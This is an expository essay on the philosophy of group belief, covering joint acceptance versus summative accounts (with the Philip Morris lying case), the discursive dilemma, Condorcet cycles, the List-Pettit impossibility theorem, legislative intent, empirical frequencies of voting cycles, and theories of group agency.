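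Some critics also object that a group can decide what to accept, whereas nobody can decide what to believe. We can't make ourselves believe the sun is shining when we can see the rain. Gilbert replies that philosophers think belief must be involuntary only because they start from individuals rather than from groups.

### Could a company choose its beliefs and so never lie?

Jennifer Lackey made the objection about choice more practical. *Group belief* (Oxford University Press) illustrates it with a slightly fictionalised version of real events. The directors of the tobacco company Philip Morris all know of overwhelming evidence that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. Because so much money is at stake, they openly agree that the company's position is that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful to health. The company then publishes this in its advertising.

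This looks like a lie. According to Lackey, a speaker lies if they state something they believe is false, intending to deceive the listener about it. But on the joint acceptance account, the company believes that smoking isn't harmful because its directors agreed to accept that claim, so it isn't lying when it says so. Any group could avoid lying by agreeing to accept whatever it wanted to say.

Schwengerer accepts that, on this account, Philip Morris isn't lying, but argues that we can still blame it for forming its belief badly. If the company has the scientific evidence, it is at fault for not adjusting its belief to fit. If only the directors have the evidence, because they never agreed to accept it as the company's, the company is at fault for lacking evidence that a tobacco company should have.

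But the joint acceptance account makes lying depend on a formality. Suppose the directors of two companies have all agreed that smoking is harmful. Both companies tell the public that it is safe, but the second company's directors first pass a resolution adopting that view. The directors have the same knowledge and motive, and the customers see the same advertisements. On this account, only the first company lies, though it is hard to see why the resolution should make the second more honest.

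Pettigrew considers the reply that Philip Morris's official procedures may not allow its directors to adopt a belief for the sake of money. But the company could change its procedures, so Pettigrew concedes that it could come to believe, in one sense, that cigarettes contain no carcinogens. It would still be liable for the harm, as people can be when they avoid finding out about a danger. Suppose I am pouring you a drink when my housemate sends a message warning that one of the bottles in the fridge contains white spirit. I don't open the message to find out which bottle, and you become seriously ill. I am liable even though I didn't know that your drink was harmful.

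The comparison shows that a company can't escape all blame by choosing its beliefs. But in the comparison I really don't know which bottle is dangerous, while the directors know exactly what is wrong with cigarettes. Their fault seems closer to that of a host who has read the message and still says the drink is water.

A third reply, from de Ridder (2022) in *Group belief reconceived*, adds a condition to the joint acceptance account that connects group belief to truth. The operative members must be jointly committed to the belief, and each must think that the procedure they used to reach it is likely to give a true answer, though they don't have to believe the answer itself. A philosophy department that carefully weighs the arguments for and against joining a larger school can meet this condition. The directors of Philip Morris don't meet it, because they know that choosing the most profitable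 answer is a bad way to find out whether smoking is harmful. So the company doesn't come to believe that smoking is safe.

This removes the false belief, but Lackey's definition of a lie also requires the company to believe that smoking is harmful. On a joint commitment account, the company doesn't believe this just because its directors privately know it. Unless they have also jointly committed themselves to that view, the company has no belief either way. Its statement would then be closer to what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech without regard for whether it is true. The company would have lied only if the directors had already adopted the view that smoking is harmful as the company's own, perhaps in an internal report.

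De Ridder's condition also makes group belief less common. The hiring committee believes that Caleb is best if its members chose him because they thought the candidate nobody ranks last is likely to be the best one, but not if they only wanted to avoid an argument. If they did think the method was reliable, its result also gives them a reason to change their own minds about Caleb, so de Ridder accepts that a group will rarely believe something that none of its members do. The account would still differ from Quinton's in the order of explanation, because members would often come to believe something as a result of the group's decision, not the other way round.

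### Lackey's account

Lackey's own account goes back to the beliefs of individual members. A group believes that p if and only if

1. a significant percentage of its operative members believe that p, and
2. their reasons for believing it, taken together, are not substantively incoherent.

This account gives the natural answer about Philip Morris. The directors believe, on the same evidence, that smoking is harmful, so the company believes it too. When the company tells the public that smoking is safe, it lies. The account also implies that the hiring committee has only agreed to put Caleb forward and doesn't believe he is best.

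The second condition deals with cases like an English department deciding whom to admit. All its members agree that Sarah Peters is the best candidate. Half think so because she is highly qualified, and the other half because she is highly unqualified and they want to ruin the department. Lackey thinks the department doesn't believe that she is the best candidate. But the two halves may mean different things by "best", in which case they never shared a belief and we don't need a second condition to exclude the case.

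Pettigrew describes a case in which people do share a belief, for contradictory reasons. Scientists are choosing between two theories, T1 and T2.

| | Half of the scientists | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Which theory is simpler? | T1 | T2 |
| Which explains more? | T2 | T1 |
| Which matters more? | Simplicity | Explanatory power |
| Which theory do they believe? | T1 | T1 |

All the scientists believe T1, but each half rejects everything in the other half's argument. On Lackey's account, the scientific community doesn't believe T1. This seems wrong to Pettigrew, because the belief would explain much of what the community does. The community funds research that matters only if T1 is true, teaches from textbooks that concentrate on T1, and hires people with the mathematics needed to understand T1.

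Lackey argues that such a state couldn't guide a group's deliberations or be open to rational criticism. Suppose new evidence shows that T1 is simpler than anyone thought, but explains less. The scientists who believe T1 because it is simple now have a better reason to believe it, and those who believe it because of what it explains have a worse one. It is then unclear whether the community's belief has become more or less justified.

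Pettigrew thinks we could answer this by looking at the community's record. If its shared conclusions have usually been true when its members' reasons were split in this way, its belief in T1 is justified. We could do the same for the pattern of reasons after the new evidence came in. The scientists can also easily use T1 when they deliberate about whom to invite to speak at their conference. None of them wants to hear a string of falsehoods, so they invite someone who works on T1. Their disagreement would matter only if they had to explain why T1 is true.

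Broncano-Berrocal makes a similar point with three students who measure the angles of an equilateral triangle with protractors. One gets 60° for each angle, another misreads the protractor and gets 61°, and the third has a faulty protractor and gets 62°. They all conclude that the angles, and therefore the sides, are equal. Their measurements contradict each other, but it would be odd to deny that the three of them believe the triangle is equilateral.

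Pluralistic ignorance is a problem for Lackey's first condition. Suppose we change the Philip Morris example so that every director secretly rejects the science and thinks smoking is safe, but assumes the others accept the science. In meetings, they all talk as if smoking were dangerous. They agree to deceive the public, warn senior managers to keep quiet and take steps to prevent leaks.

On Lackey's account, this board believes that smoking is safe, because all its members believe it for much the same reasons. Its public denials then aren't lies, even though the board planned them as lies. The belief also doesn't explain why the board is so worried about leaks. Lackey thinks that a group's beliefs must be able to figure in its deliberations, but this board deliberates on the basis that smoking is dangerous.

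We could reply that the board is wrong about what it believes, as a person can be. Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, argues that Lackey's account makes groups especially likely to lack self-knowledge and may give them another way to escape the charge of lying. This is awkward for Lackey's account, which is meant to hold groups responsible for what they say.

The first condition is hard to repair. If we count every belief that members express, sincerely or not, then a board whose members cynically tell each other that their product is safe will count as believing it. If we count only sincerely expressed beliefs, a group of mathematicians won't count as believing that 2 + 2 = 4 unless they have told each other so. The example of the secretive board is contrived, but directors do sometimes hide their opinions from each other. And as with the obnoxious chief executive, an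 outsider might still want to know what the directors privately think.

### Recent attempts to combine the accounts

One recent proposal, the cognitive non-summative account, still requires members to believe something but changes what they must believe. On this account, a group believes that p if and only if enough of its members believe "p, given the considerations that apply to us as a group", and they are mutually aware of this.

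The hiring committee then has a belief about Caleb that its members share. Each may think he is the best candidate given that they have to agree on someone, even though none of them thinks he is the best candidate without that condition. The jury fits too, because every juror can believe that the defendant is innocent given the evidence they are allowed to use. But the directors of Philip Morris don't believe that smoking is safe given the company's profits, since profits don't affect how harmful smoking is.

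The last example also shows that the proposal works best for beliefs about what to choose. A group's needs can change which choice is best for it, just as a small budget can make a used car the best one to buy, but they can't change whether a factual claim is true. Even for beliefs about what to choose, the members' shared belief seems to be that Caleb is the best compromise, which is not what people normally mean by "the committee believes Caleb is the best candidate". The requirement of mutual awareness also excludes the silent passengers on the train.

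Faria defends a weaker summative claim, that a group believes something only if at least one of its members does. This gives only a necessary condition for group belief, so it doesn't imply that a divided Vatican council believes both sides. But it still rules out a group belief that no member shares.

Faria therefore has to explain cases like Caleb's, and uses two similar ones to do so. In one, every member of a church committee privately supports gay marriage, but they jointly agree that it should not be allowed because they want to represent the church's traditional view. In the other, 200 people rank ten birds by beauty from photographs. Their first choices vary widely, but they all rank a bird called BlueBird second, and after discussion they name it the most beautiful. According to Faria, these groups accept the claims without believing them, because the members chose their answers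 voluntarily and for reasons unrelated to whether the answers were true.

Individuals do the same. A president who thinks euthanasia is immoral may sign a bill legalising it because a large majority in parliament voted for the bill. We would say that the president accepts the law without having come to believe in it. Faria also argues that, under de Ridder's condition, a group is unlikely to have a belief that no member shares, since people who trust a procedure usually believe its result.

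A pluralist thinks that groups have more than one kind of belief, so we don't need to choose a single account. Broncano-Berrocal combines pluralism with a summative approach and distinguishes three kinds of group belief, using the example of whether Facebook believes that remote work is less efficient. The figures below are for an invented company with 1,000 members, ten of whom are directors. One director, the founder, controls 60% of the votes.

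| Kind of belief | Whose beliefs count | Is remote work efficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant | All members equally | Yes (620 of 1,000 think so) |
| Operative | The directors equally | No (six of the ten think it isn't) |
| Authorised | The directors, weighted by their votes | Yes (the founder thinks so) |

Two people who both know all of these figures can therefore still disagree about what the company believes, since one may have the directors in mind and the other the staff.

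All three kinds still require some members to hold the belief, so the committee's view of Caleb isn't a group belief of any kind. To defend this restriction, Broncano-Berrocal compares the main accounts on eight examples, including the Zuni, the obnoxious chief executive and the two committees with the same members. The basic summative approach and the joint acceptance account each fit four of them. We can't conclude much from this tie, because philosophers can always invent more examples. Broncano-Berrocal prefers the summative approach partly because it also fits general criteria for belief, such as that belief is involuntary and aims at truth.

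But philosophers developed those criteria by thinking about individuals, and Gilbert and Pilchman warn against assuming the same criteria apply to groups. They point out that Plato, in the *Republic*, examined justice in a city and in a person separately, although he expected the two to have something in common. They think we should likewise study group belief separately from individual belief, starting from what people mean when they say a group believes something.

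That is reasonable advice, but people also want to know whether a group was honest, and to judge that we need an account that connects the group's beliefs to what someone in it took to be true. The joint acceptance account is more useful when we want to know what position a committee will defend, or what its members can fairly expect each other to say in public.

List's distinction between aggregate, common and corporate attitudes allows for both purposes, since only aggregate and common attitudes consist of what the members think. But List reserves corporate attitudes for groups that are agents. Pettigrew drops that requirement, because a jury or hiring committee can have an official view without doing enough to count as an agent.

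## Can members with consistent views add up to a group with inconsistent ones?

Yes, and it can happen with only three members. In an example from List, three people each consider two unrelated claims, p and q, and whether both are true.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Believes | Believes | Believes |
| Person 2 | Believes | Disbelieves | Disbelieves |
| Person 3 | Disbelieves | Believes | Disbelieves |
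| Majority | Believes | Believes | Disbelieves |

Each person's views are consistent. But if the group believes whatever most of its members believe, it believes p, believes q and disbelieves "p and q". We have seen that a group can contradict itself if half its members are enough for a group belief, but this group does so even though, on each question, two thirds of its members agree.

Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable for breach of contract if and only if both p (the contract forbade a certain action) and q (the defendant did it). If three judges hold the views in the table, most think the contract forbade the action and most think the defendant did it, but most think the defendant isn't liable. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described such cases in 1986, and List mentions a similar example from 1921 in *The theory of judgment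 aggregation* (2009). Philosophers call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

The inconsistency arises because different people make up the two majorities. Judges 1 and 2 accept p, judges 1 and 3 accept q, and only judge 1 accepts both. Sometimes nobody belongs to all the majorities. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines three co-owners of a company deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They think they should do so only if the danger is serious, the protection works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each of them rejects a different one of these claims. Each claim therefore has the support of two co-owners, but all three oppose giving up the pay rise.

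A group can also contradict itself over time. Suppose a political party has ruled out borrowing, and its members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. These decisions may commit the party to cutting other spending, but a majority may still vote against those cuts in September.

Majority voting by consistent members gives consistent results when the questions are unrelated. It also does so when the only conflicts are between pairs of claims, because any two majorities share at least one member, who would have to accept both conflicting claims. Three majorities don't have to share a member, so the group's views can become inconsistent once it considers three claims that can't all be true, although any two of them can.

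### Preferences that go round in a circle

The Marquis de Condorcet found a similar problem with preferences in 1785. Suppose three friends have to agree on one breakfast.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Bagels | Pancakes | Cereal |
| Ben | Pancakes | Cereal | Bagels |
| Carol | Cereal | Bagels | Pancakes |

Alice and Carol prefer bagels to pancakes, Alice and Ben prefer pancakes to cereal, and Ben and Carol prefer cereal to bagels. Whichever breakfast they choose, there is another that two of the three prefer. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote.

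If the friends vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the breakfast. They eat cereal if the first vote is between bagels and pancakes, bagels if it is between pancakes and cereal, and pancakes if it is between cereal and bagels.

List shows that a cycle is a case of the discursive dilemma. "Bagels are better than pancakes", "pancakes are better than cereal" and "cereal is better than bagels" can't all be true, but any two can be true together. Each friend accepts only two of these claims, but each of the three has majority support.

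### Why changing the voting rule doesn't help

Other rules besides majority voting have this problem. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) proves that no aggregation rule can meet all of the following conditions if a group has at least two members and has to judge p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q".

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule gives a result for every possible combination of members' views, as long as each member's own views meet the last three conditions below |
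| Anonymity | The result stays the same if members swap views with each other |
| Systematicity | The group's judgment on a claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim |
| Completeness | For every claim, the group accepts either the claim or its negation |
| Consistency | The group never accepts both a claim and its negation |
| Deductive closure | If a claim under consideration follows from claims the group accepts, the group accepts it too |

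The three people in the first table show why the conditions clash. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the group accepts a claim depends only on how many people accept it. Two people accept p, two accept q, and two accept the negation of "p and q", so the group must accept all three claims or none of them.

If the group accepts all three, then by deductive closure it must also accept "p and q", which contradicts the negation it has accepted. If it accepts none of them, then by completeness it must accept "p and q", since it hasn't accepted the negation. But p follows from "p and q", so not accepting p breaks deductive closure.

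The proof extends to larger groups. For an odd number of members, we add people in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three claims, so the claims still have equal support. For an even number, we suppose that half the members accept "p and q" and half accept its negation. The group must treat the two alike, so it accepts both or neither.

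This argument doesn't depend on what share of the votes a claim needs, so requiring two thirds or unanimity doesn't avoid the problem. Kenneth Arrow had already proved a similar theorem about preferences. When there are three or more options, the only rules that always avoid cycles and meet a few other modest conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always become the group's.

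### What a group can give up

Groups do reach consistent decisions, so in practice they must give up at least one of the conditions.

A group can give up universal domain and rely on its members not to disagree in ways that make the majority's views inconsistent. Suppose we can line up five people so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group's views are that person's views, and they are consistent if that person is. This might work for a group whose members differ mainly in how left-wing they are, but it isn't guaranteed to, because the next question may divide them differently.

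If a group gives up anonymity, one member can decide everything. The group is then as consistent as that member, but nobody else's views count. List reports a later theorem by Pauly and van Hees that dictatorship is the only possibility left if a group drops anonymity and keeps the other conditions. A milder arrangement lets a chair decide only when the votes conflict, but this also gives up systematicity.

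A group can give up completeness, which means leaving some questions open. If the court accepts a claim only when more than two thirds of the judges do, it can't accept three claims that can't all be true. Any three groups of that size have at least one judge in common, and that judge would have to accept all three claims. With k conflicting claims, the required share is more than (k − 1)/k. The drawback is deadlock. In a court of three, more than two thirds means all three judges, and these judges aren't unanimous on anything. The court would therefore have no view on whether the defendant is liable, although it exists to decide such questions.

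Another option is to give up consistency or deductive closure. This does no harm in an opinion poll, since nobody expects the people in a sample to act together. But a court can't act on the judgment that a defendant both is and isn't liable, and if it refuses to draw the conclusion that follows from its findings, it's unclear what purpose the findings serve.

The remaining condition is systematicity. List thinks relaxing part of it is the most promising option, because the group can then settle some claims by voting and others by reasoning.

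### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

Under a premise-based rule, a group votes on the premises and accepts the conclusion that follows from the results. Under a conclusion-based rule, it votes only on the conclusion. In the contract case, the same judges with the same opinions find the defendant liable under the premise-based rule but not under the conclusion-based rule.

The premise-based rule has the advantage of letting the court give reasons for its verdict. With a conclusion-based rule, the court can announce that two of the three judges think the defendant isn't liable, but it can't give a shared reason, because one thinks the contract didn't forbid the action and the other thinks the defendant didn't do it. The workers' example shows the main disadvantage of the premise-based rule. The workers would have to give up their pay rise, even though they all think they shouldn't.

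The premise-based rule also gives members a reason to misreport their opinions. Judge 3 thinks the defendant did the act but that the contract didn't forbid it. If all the judges vote sincerely on the premises, the court finds the defendant liable, which Judge 3 thinks is wrong. If Judge 3 insincerely votes that the defendant didn't do it, that view wins by two votes to one and the court finds the defendant not liable.

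It isn't always obvious which claims are the premises, either. Suppose a government's members vote on three claims:

- We can afford a budget deficit.
- If we can afford a deficit, we should spend more on health care.
- We should spend more on health care.

A third of the members accept all three claims, a third accept only the first, and a third accept only the second. If the group votes by majority on the deficit claim and then on the conditional claim, it accepts both and is committed to spending more on health. If it votes on the deficit claim and then on the spending claim, it accepts the first and rejects the second, so it has to reject the conditional claim to stay consistent. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore decide whether the group supports more health spending.

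The group could also adopt whichever consistent set of views has the fewest disagreements with its members, counted over all the claims. This avoids choosing premises. But in the contract case it produces a three-way tie, because adopting any one judge's views leaves two disagreements with each of the other judges. The verdict would then depend on how the court broke the tie.

### A hundred safety testers

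An example from Pettigrew suggests that a group can be right to accept a conclusion that all its members reject, although the workers' example may seem to show otherwise. At a factory, 100 people check whether a batch of pencil sharpeners is safe. They all watch the machinery carry out the same 100 tests, and they agree that the batch is safe if and only if it passes every test. Each tester believes that it passed 99 of the tests but doesn't believe that it passed the remaining one, which is different for each person.

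None of the 100 testers believes that the batch is safe, but for each test, 99 of them believe that the batch passed. On the summative account, the group doesn't believe the batch is safe. Pettigrew thinks the group does, as a premise-based account implies.

Whether this conclusion is sensible depends on why the testers have doubts. If each of them blinked during one test, the other 99 saw the batch pass it, and the sharpeners are probably safe. But if each tester is the factory's expert on the test they doubt, and has noticed something the others couldn't see, then in every vote the majority overrules the person who knows most about that test.

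The figure of 99 out of 100 is the share of testers who accept each result, not the probability that the result is correct. If the batch independently had a 99% chance of having passed each test, it would have only about a 37% chance of having passed all 100. The group's conclusion is reasonable if agreement among 99 testers makes each result much more certain than 99%. It would if the testers made mistakes independently, but not if they all relied on something misleading, such as a faulty gauge.

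Pettigrew doesn't think we should always count opinions about the premises. To know whether Russia believed in 1916 that Rasputin was evil, we don't need to know why any Russian believed it. And like Lackey's account, a premise-based account may imply that the scientists who believe T1 for contradictory reasons don't believe it as a community. Pettigrew suggests that whether to count opinions about the premises depends on what we want to know. We ask about the Russians to find out how common an opinion was, but we ask the testers because we want to learn about the tests.

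### Changing the verdict without changing anyone's mind about it

Under majority voting, the group's attitude to a claim depends only on the members' attitudes to that claim, a property List calls propositionwise supervenience. If the group changes its view on whether a defendant is liable, at least one member must have changed their view on that question.

Premise-based rules don't have this property. Suppose Judge 2 persuades Judge 3 that the contract did forbid the action but that the defendant didn't do it.

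| | Judges who think the contract forbade it | Judges who think the defendant did it | Judges who think the defendant is liable | Premise-based verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Liable |
| After | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Not liable |

Judge 3 still thinks the defendant isn't liable, and no other judge has changed their mind about liability, but the verdict is different. So we can't work out the verdict even if we know every judge's view on liability, nor can we tell from the verdict what most of them think about it.

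List doubts that the results of premise-based rules are aggregate attitudes in the ordinary sense. They may be closer to what the group would accept if it were an agent. Pettit uses the discursive dilemma to argue that some groups are agents.

### Is there a "will of the people"?

If a group's attitude depends on the rule used to combine its members' attitudes, a question about what the group prefers may have no answer until someone specifies the rule. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that there is no "will of the people" apart from the voting procedure used to find it.

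A claim about what a group wants can be hard to assess even when the majority's preferences don't form a cycle. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) discusses the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, in which voters ranked the candidates. Kurt Wright would have won if the city had counted only first choices. Bob Kiss won under the city's rule, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes in each round and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices. Andy Montroll would have beaten each of the others in a head-to-head vote. The voters' rankings are the same in all three cases, so "Burlington wanted Kiss as mayor" is hard to assess without adding "under the city's voting rule".

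Voting rules can pick different winners even when most voters have the same first choice. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) gives an example in which 60% of voters rank three candidates A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Candidate A wins every head-to-head vote, but B wins on the Borda score, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second. From every 100 voters, A gets 120 points and B gets 140.

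Even given Riker's point, some answers are better than others. If all the voters prefer one candidate to another, a rule that ranks the other one higher is a bad summary of what they want. Different rules also often agree. When Barbaro and Kurella applied the Borda score to survey data from 253 elections, about 93% of the Borda winners were also Condorcet winners.

### Does a legislature have intentions?

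Courts often interpret a law by asking what the legislature intended. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle objected to this in his 1992 article "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'". The New Rambler's *The Best of All Possible Congresses* gives a simple version of the argument: many legislators have many intentions, and there is no clear way to add them together, so there is no legislative intent.

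Suppose a legislature bans "motor vehicles" from parks. A third of its members intend the law to cover electric bicycles and scooters, a third intend it to cover only the bicycles, and a third only the scooters. Most members intend to ban the bicycles and most intend to ban the scooters, but most intend to ban only one of the two. If the legislature intends whatever most of its members intend, its intentions contradict each other. Shepsle called legislative intent "an internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression".

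Many lawyers have the same doubts. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, finds that several otherwise opposed schools of legal thought share the idea that a body like Congress has no actual intention about the difficult questions that reach the courts.

In *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent*, Tan (2024) argues that a legislature can intend what a large enough share of its members intend. One example is an amendment to Australia's Migration Act. After a court decided that the act's rules on fair hearings weren't exhaustive, the minister introduced the amendment and said it would make the act's requirements apply to all visa applications. Parliament passed it. On Tan's view, parliament intended what the minister described, because a majority agreed to it.

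Tan has two replies to the objection that a group's preferences can form a cycle. The first is that cycles don't arise if we can place legislators on a single scale from conservative to liberal, because the option preferred by the legislator in the middle then beats the others. Tan cites Farber and Frickey, who argue that voting records make this a reasonable assumption about the United States. The second is that elections and courts with several judges also combine individual views, so if the possibility of a cycle shows that legislatures have no intentions, it should also show that voters never choose a government and these courts never reach a decision.

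The comparison with elections and courts is less convincing, because elections and courts have official rules for combining votes. A legislature has an official rule for passing a text, but usually none for combining its members' intentions about what the text means. In the park example, we know that the ban passed, but we can't infer from the voting rule whether the ban covers scooters.

Even so, Shepsle's argument shows that legislative intent can be contradictory, not that it always is. If most legislators voted for the Migration Act amendment to reverse the court's decision, and no majority had a conflicting aim, we can say without contradiction that parliament intended to reverse it. It may be hard to show that most of them had that aim, since many legislators don't read the bills they vote on. Tan argues that they can still learn about the bills from their parties and defer to party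 experts.

Another objection is that an intention shared by most legislators may not belong to the legislature. If most of a law school's lecturers prefer the colour black, it would be odd to say that the law school prefers it. Tan replies that even a large, uncoordinated group can have an intention, as when a spontaneous protest communicates a message.

Other defenders of legislative intent do not treat it as a combination of the members' intentions. According to a review of *The Nature of Legislative Intent* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Richard Ekins thinks that sceptical arguments like Shepsle's succeed only against intent understood as an aggregate. Collins and Tan, in *Legislative Intent and Agency*, argue that a legislature is an agent whose intentions can differ from any summary of what its members intend.

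### How often do cycles occur?

When voters rank the candidates, we can check for a Condorcet winner directly. Todd and Volić did this for several large collections of elections and polls.

| Collection | Number | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, ranked-choice elections | 538 | 536 (99.6%) |
| Scotland, council elections | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) |
| Australia, state and mayoral elections | 328 | 328 (100%) |
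| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) |

Both American exceptions were cycles. In a 2021 election for a Minneapolis council seat, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab, there would have been no cycle. In a 2022 election for the Oakland school board, the three margins were 46, 299 and 557 votes.

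The figure for online polls is harder to interpret, because two options can tie when few people vote. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles in a varied set of rankings. In 86% of cases, one option beat all the others. In another 8%, at least one option was unbeaten but had tied with another. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to another, which requires a cycle. That share was 35% for rankings of cities, so cycles aren't always rare.

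Most national elections don't ask voters for a full ranking. Barbaro and Kurella therefore used surveys from 59 countries in which people rated parties or presidential candidates on an 11-point scale, and turned the ratings into rankings. They found no cycle that prevented a Condorcet winner in 212 parliamentary elections, and only one in 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the answers to correct for underrepresented groups of voters. They also checked every set of three parties or candidates, including those with no chance of winning, and found cycles in five of 8,099.

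Other researchers have found likely cycles in the 1994 Danish election and the 2016 US election. Barbaro and Kurella also cite Desai and Kalandrakis's study of 196 parliamentary elections, which found that usually no party strictly beat all the others, although there was always at least one that no other party beat.

Cycles are rare in these surveys because people tend to prefer parties close to their own political position, so relatively few put a centrist party last. The Dutch election of 2017 is an example. Among 938 people surveyed, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 15 votes, and the VVD beat the GreenLeft party by eight. D66 also beat GreenLeft. Reversing the two narrow results would create a cycle, but only about 50 people ranked GreenLeft first, the VVD second and D66 third, which is the only ranking that helps to reverse both. Adding people with other rankings would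 mostly help one reversal and hinder the other, or make no difference to one of them.

These results are about voters choosing between parties or candidates. Legislators can also invent new options, which makes cycles much easier to produce. Suppose three legislators are dividing $300 million between their districts by majority vote. In any division, at least one district gets some money, and the other two legislators can do better by splitting that money between their own districts. So every division loses to some other division, even though each legislator just wants as much as possible for their own district.

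## When does the group itself have beliefs and intentions?

List reserves corporate attitudes for groups that are agents, so before we can say that a company itself wants a merger, we need to know what makes something an agent. List and Philip Pettit, who developed an influential theory of group agents, use a definition that isn't specific to groups. As List states it, an intentional agent is a system in some environment that has

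- beliefs about what that environment is like,
- desires or goals about what it would like to achieve there, and
- a capacity to act so as to pursue those goals in line with its beliefs.

Humans, cats and dogs meet this definition, and a sophisticated enough robot could. Even a thermostat might, since it registers the temperature, has a target and switches on the heating. List isn't troubled by such trivial cases, because he means the definition to be undemanding. It doesn't require consciousness, and calling something an agent in this sense implies nothing about its moral status.

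A group is an agent if its organisation allows it to meet all three conditions through what its members do. List thinks the US Supreme Court arguably qualifies. It has procedures for reaching judgments, and those judgments guide what it does next. The people in Times Square at a given moment each have beliefs and goals, but nothing turns these into beliefs and goals of the crowd. If it starts to rain and they all run for cover, each person has made a separate decision to run.

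List defines attitudes by their function. A belief is a state that represents the agent's environment, a desire is a state that sets a target, and the two together guide what the agent does. In a company, the state that works as a belief might consist of a report the board has approved and the managers who make plans based on it. Defining attitudes this way avoids a circle. The account can look circular because corporate attitudes are the attitudes of group agents, and group agents are groups that have such attitudes, but the functional definition explains what an attitude is without mentioning groups.

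An agent also has to be at least somewhat rational, or there is no reason to explain its behaviour by beliefs and goals. When people in a stampede push in all directions and some get crushed, we explain this by how the individuals affected each other, not by what the crowd wanted. We assume that a person is an agent unless their behaviour is persistently and globally irrational, but List thinks the burden of proof is on whoever says a group is one. Still, a group doesn't have to be more rational than a person to be an agent. A company whose advertisements sometimes contradict each other can still be an agent, but one whose departments constantly undo each other's work probably isn't.

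### Why a group's views can depart from its members' views

We have seen how a political party that rules out borrowing can commit itself, vote by vote, to spending cuts that most of its members oppose. If it follows the majority and rejects the cuts, its budget won't balance. It could make the cuts anyway or reverse one of its earlier decisions, but most members oppose the cuts and still support each of those decisions. Any consistent position the party takes will therefore include at least one view that most members reject.

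Pettit argues that any group that avows purposes will face this problem, and that it is bound to solve it by imposing reason on the views of the group as a whole. He calls groups that do this social integrates and considers them subjects in their own right, with minds sharply discontinuous with those of their members. He doesn't think they have a collective consciousness.

List calls the resulting relation between a group and its members holistic supervenience. The group's attitude to a claim depends on the members' attitudes to a set of connected claims, and on other things the members contribute. So the party's position on the cuts can't change unless what its members think or do changes, but we can't work out that position from their opinions about the cuts alone.

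*Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend 2013) discusses a puzzle raised by Pettit's account of how such a group comes into existence. On this account, a group becomes an agent when its members undertake to reason as a group, but it is hard to see how the group could do this unless it were already an agent. One answer is that the members can do it as individuals. Five people can each agree that their later decisions must fit their earlier ones, just as they can each agree to meet on Tuesdays. They don't need to be a group agent to adopt this rule, though they may become one if they go on to follow it.

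### A mind or a procedure?

Suppose a clerk enters three judges' votes on two premises into a spreadsheet, which calculates that the defendant is liable, but two of the judges disagree. It would be strange to conclude from this mismatch that the judges and the spreadsheet together have a mind.

On List's definition, a belief has to guide action, but here the result isn't used for anything after it is calculated. There is more reason to say the court believes that the defendant is liable if it orders him to pay, relies on the finding when he brings a related case, and reconsiders it when new evidence comes in. The discursive dilemma therefore shows that if a group is an agent, its beliefs can't always be the majority's beliefs, but not that every group with a rule for avoiding contradictions is an agent.

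Pettigrew thinks the jury that had to ignore inadmissible evidence has an official view but isn't an agent, for two reasons. First, in an agent, evidence produces beliefs and beliefs produce actions, but this jury hears a decisive piece of evidence and then reaches its verdict without using it. Second, a jury does too little for its behaviour to form a pattern that beliefs and desires could explain.

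*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* describes a way to test whether the Supreme Court has a mind of its own. When the Court faces a discursive dilemma, it may state a premise that only a minority of its judges support. If such premises influence later cases as much as reasons that a majority supported, this would suggest that the Court has views of its own. If they have less influence, the Court's views would seem to reduce to those of its judges. But equal influence would be weaker evidence than it seems, because individual judges may have learned to treat whatever a decision states as binding, which wouldn't require the Court to have a mind.

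### Functionalism and interpretivism

Philosophers who think that groups can have beliefs disagree about what such a belief consists in. Pettigrew states the two main views as follows.

Functionalism is the view that a group believes that p if and only if it has states whose relations to each other and to its actions make it an agent, and one of those states plays the role of a belief that p.

According to interpretivism, a group believes that p if and only if ascribing that belief to it is the best way to explain and predict its behaviour.

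The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change fits functionalism well. It has rules for gathering and processing evidence, and its committees pass their conclusions to other committees, which combine them into the final reports. We can identify which stages of this process work as evidence, which as beliefs and which as actions. An interpretivist would probably agree that the panel has beliefs, because a group with such states usually behaves as if it had them.

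Deborah Tollefsen is one of the main defenders of interpretivism about groups. In *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, Tollefsen (2002) argues that some groups are literally intentional agents and that social scientists have good reason to accept explanations that treat them as such. According to a review of her book *Groups as Agents*, she starts from how we make sense of each other, which doesn't require knowing how anyone works inside. If a friend sets off for the bakery with an empty bag, we assume she is rational and ascribe the beliefs a rational person in her position ought to have, such as that the bakery is open.

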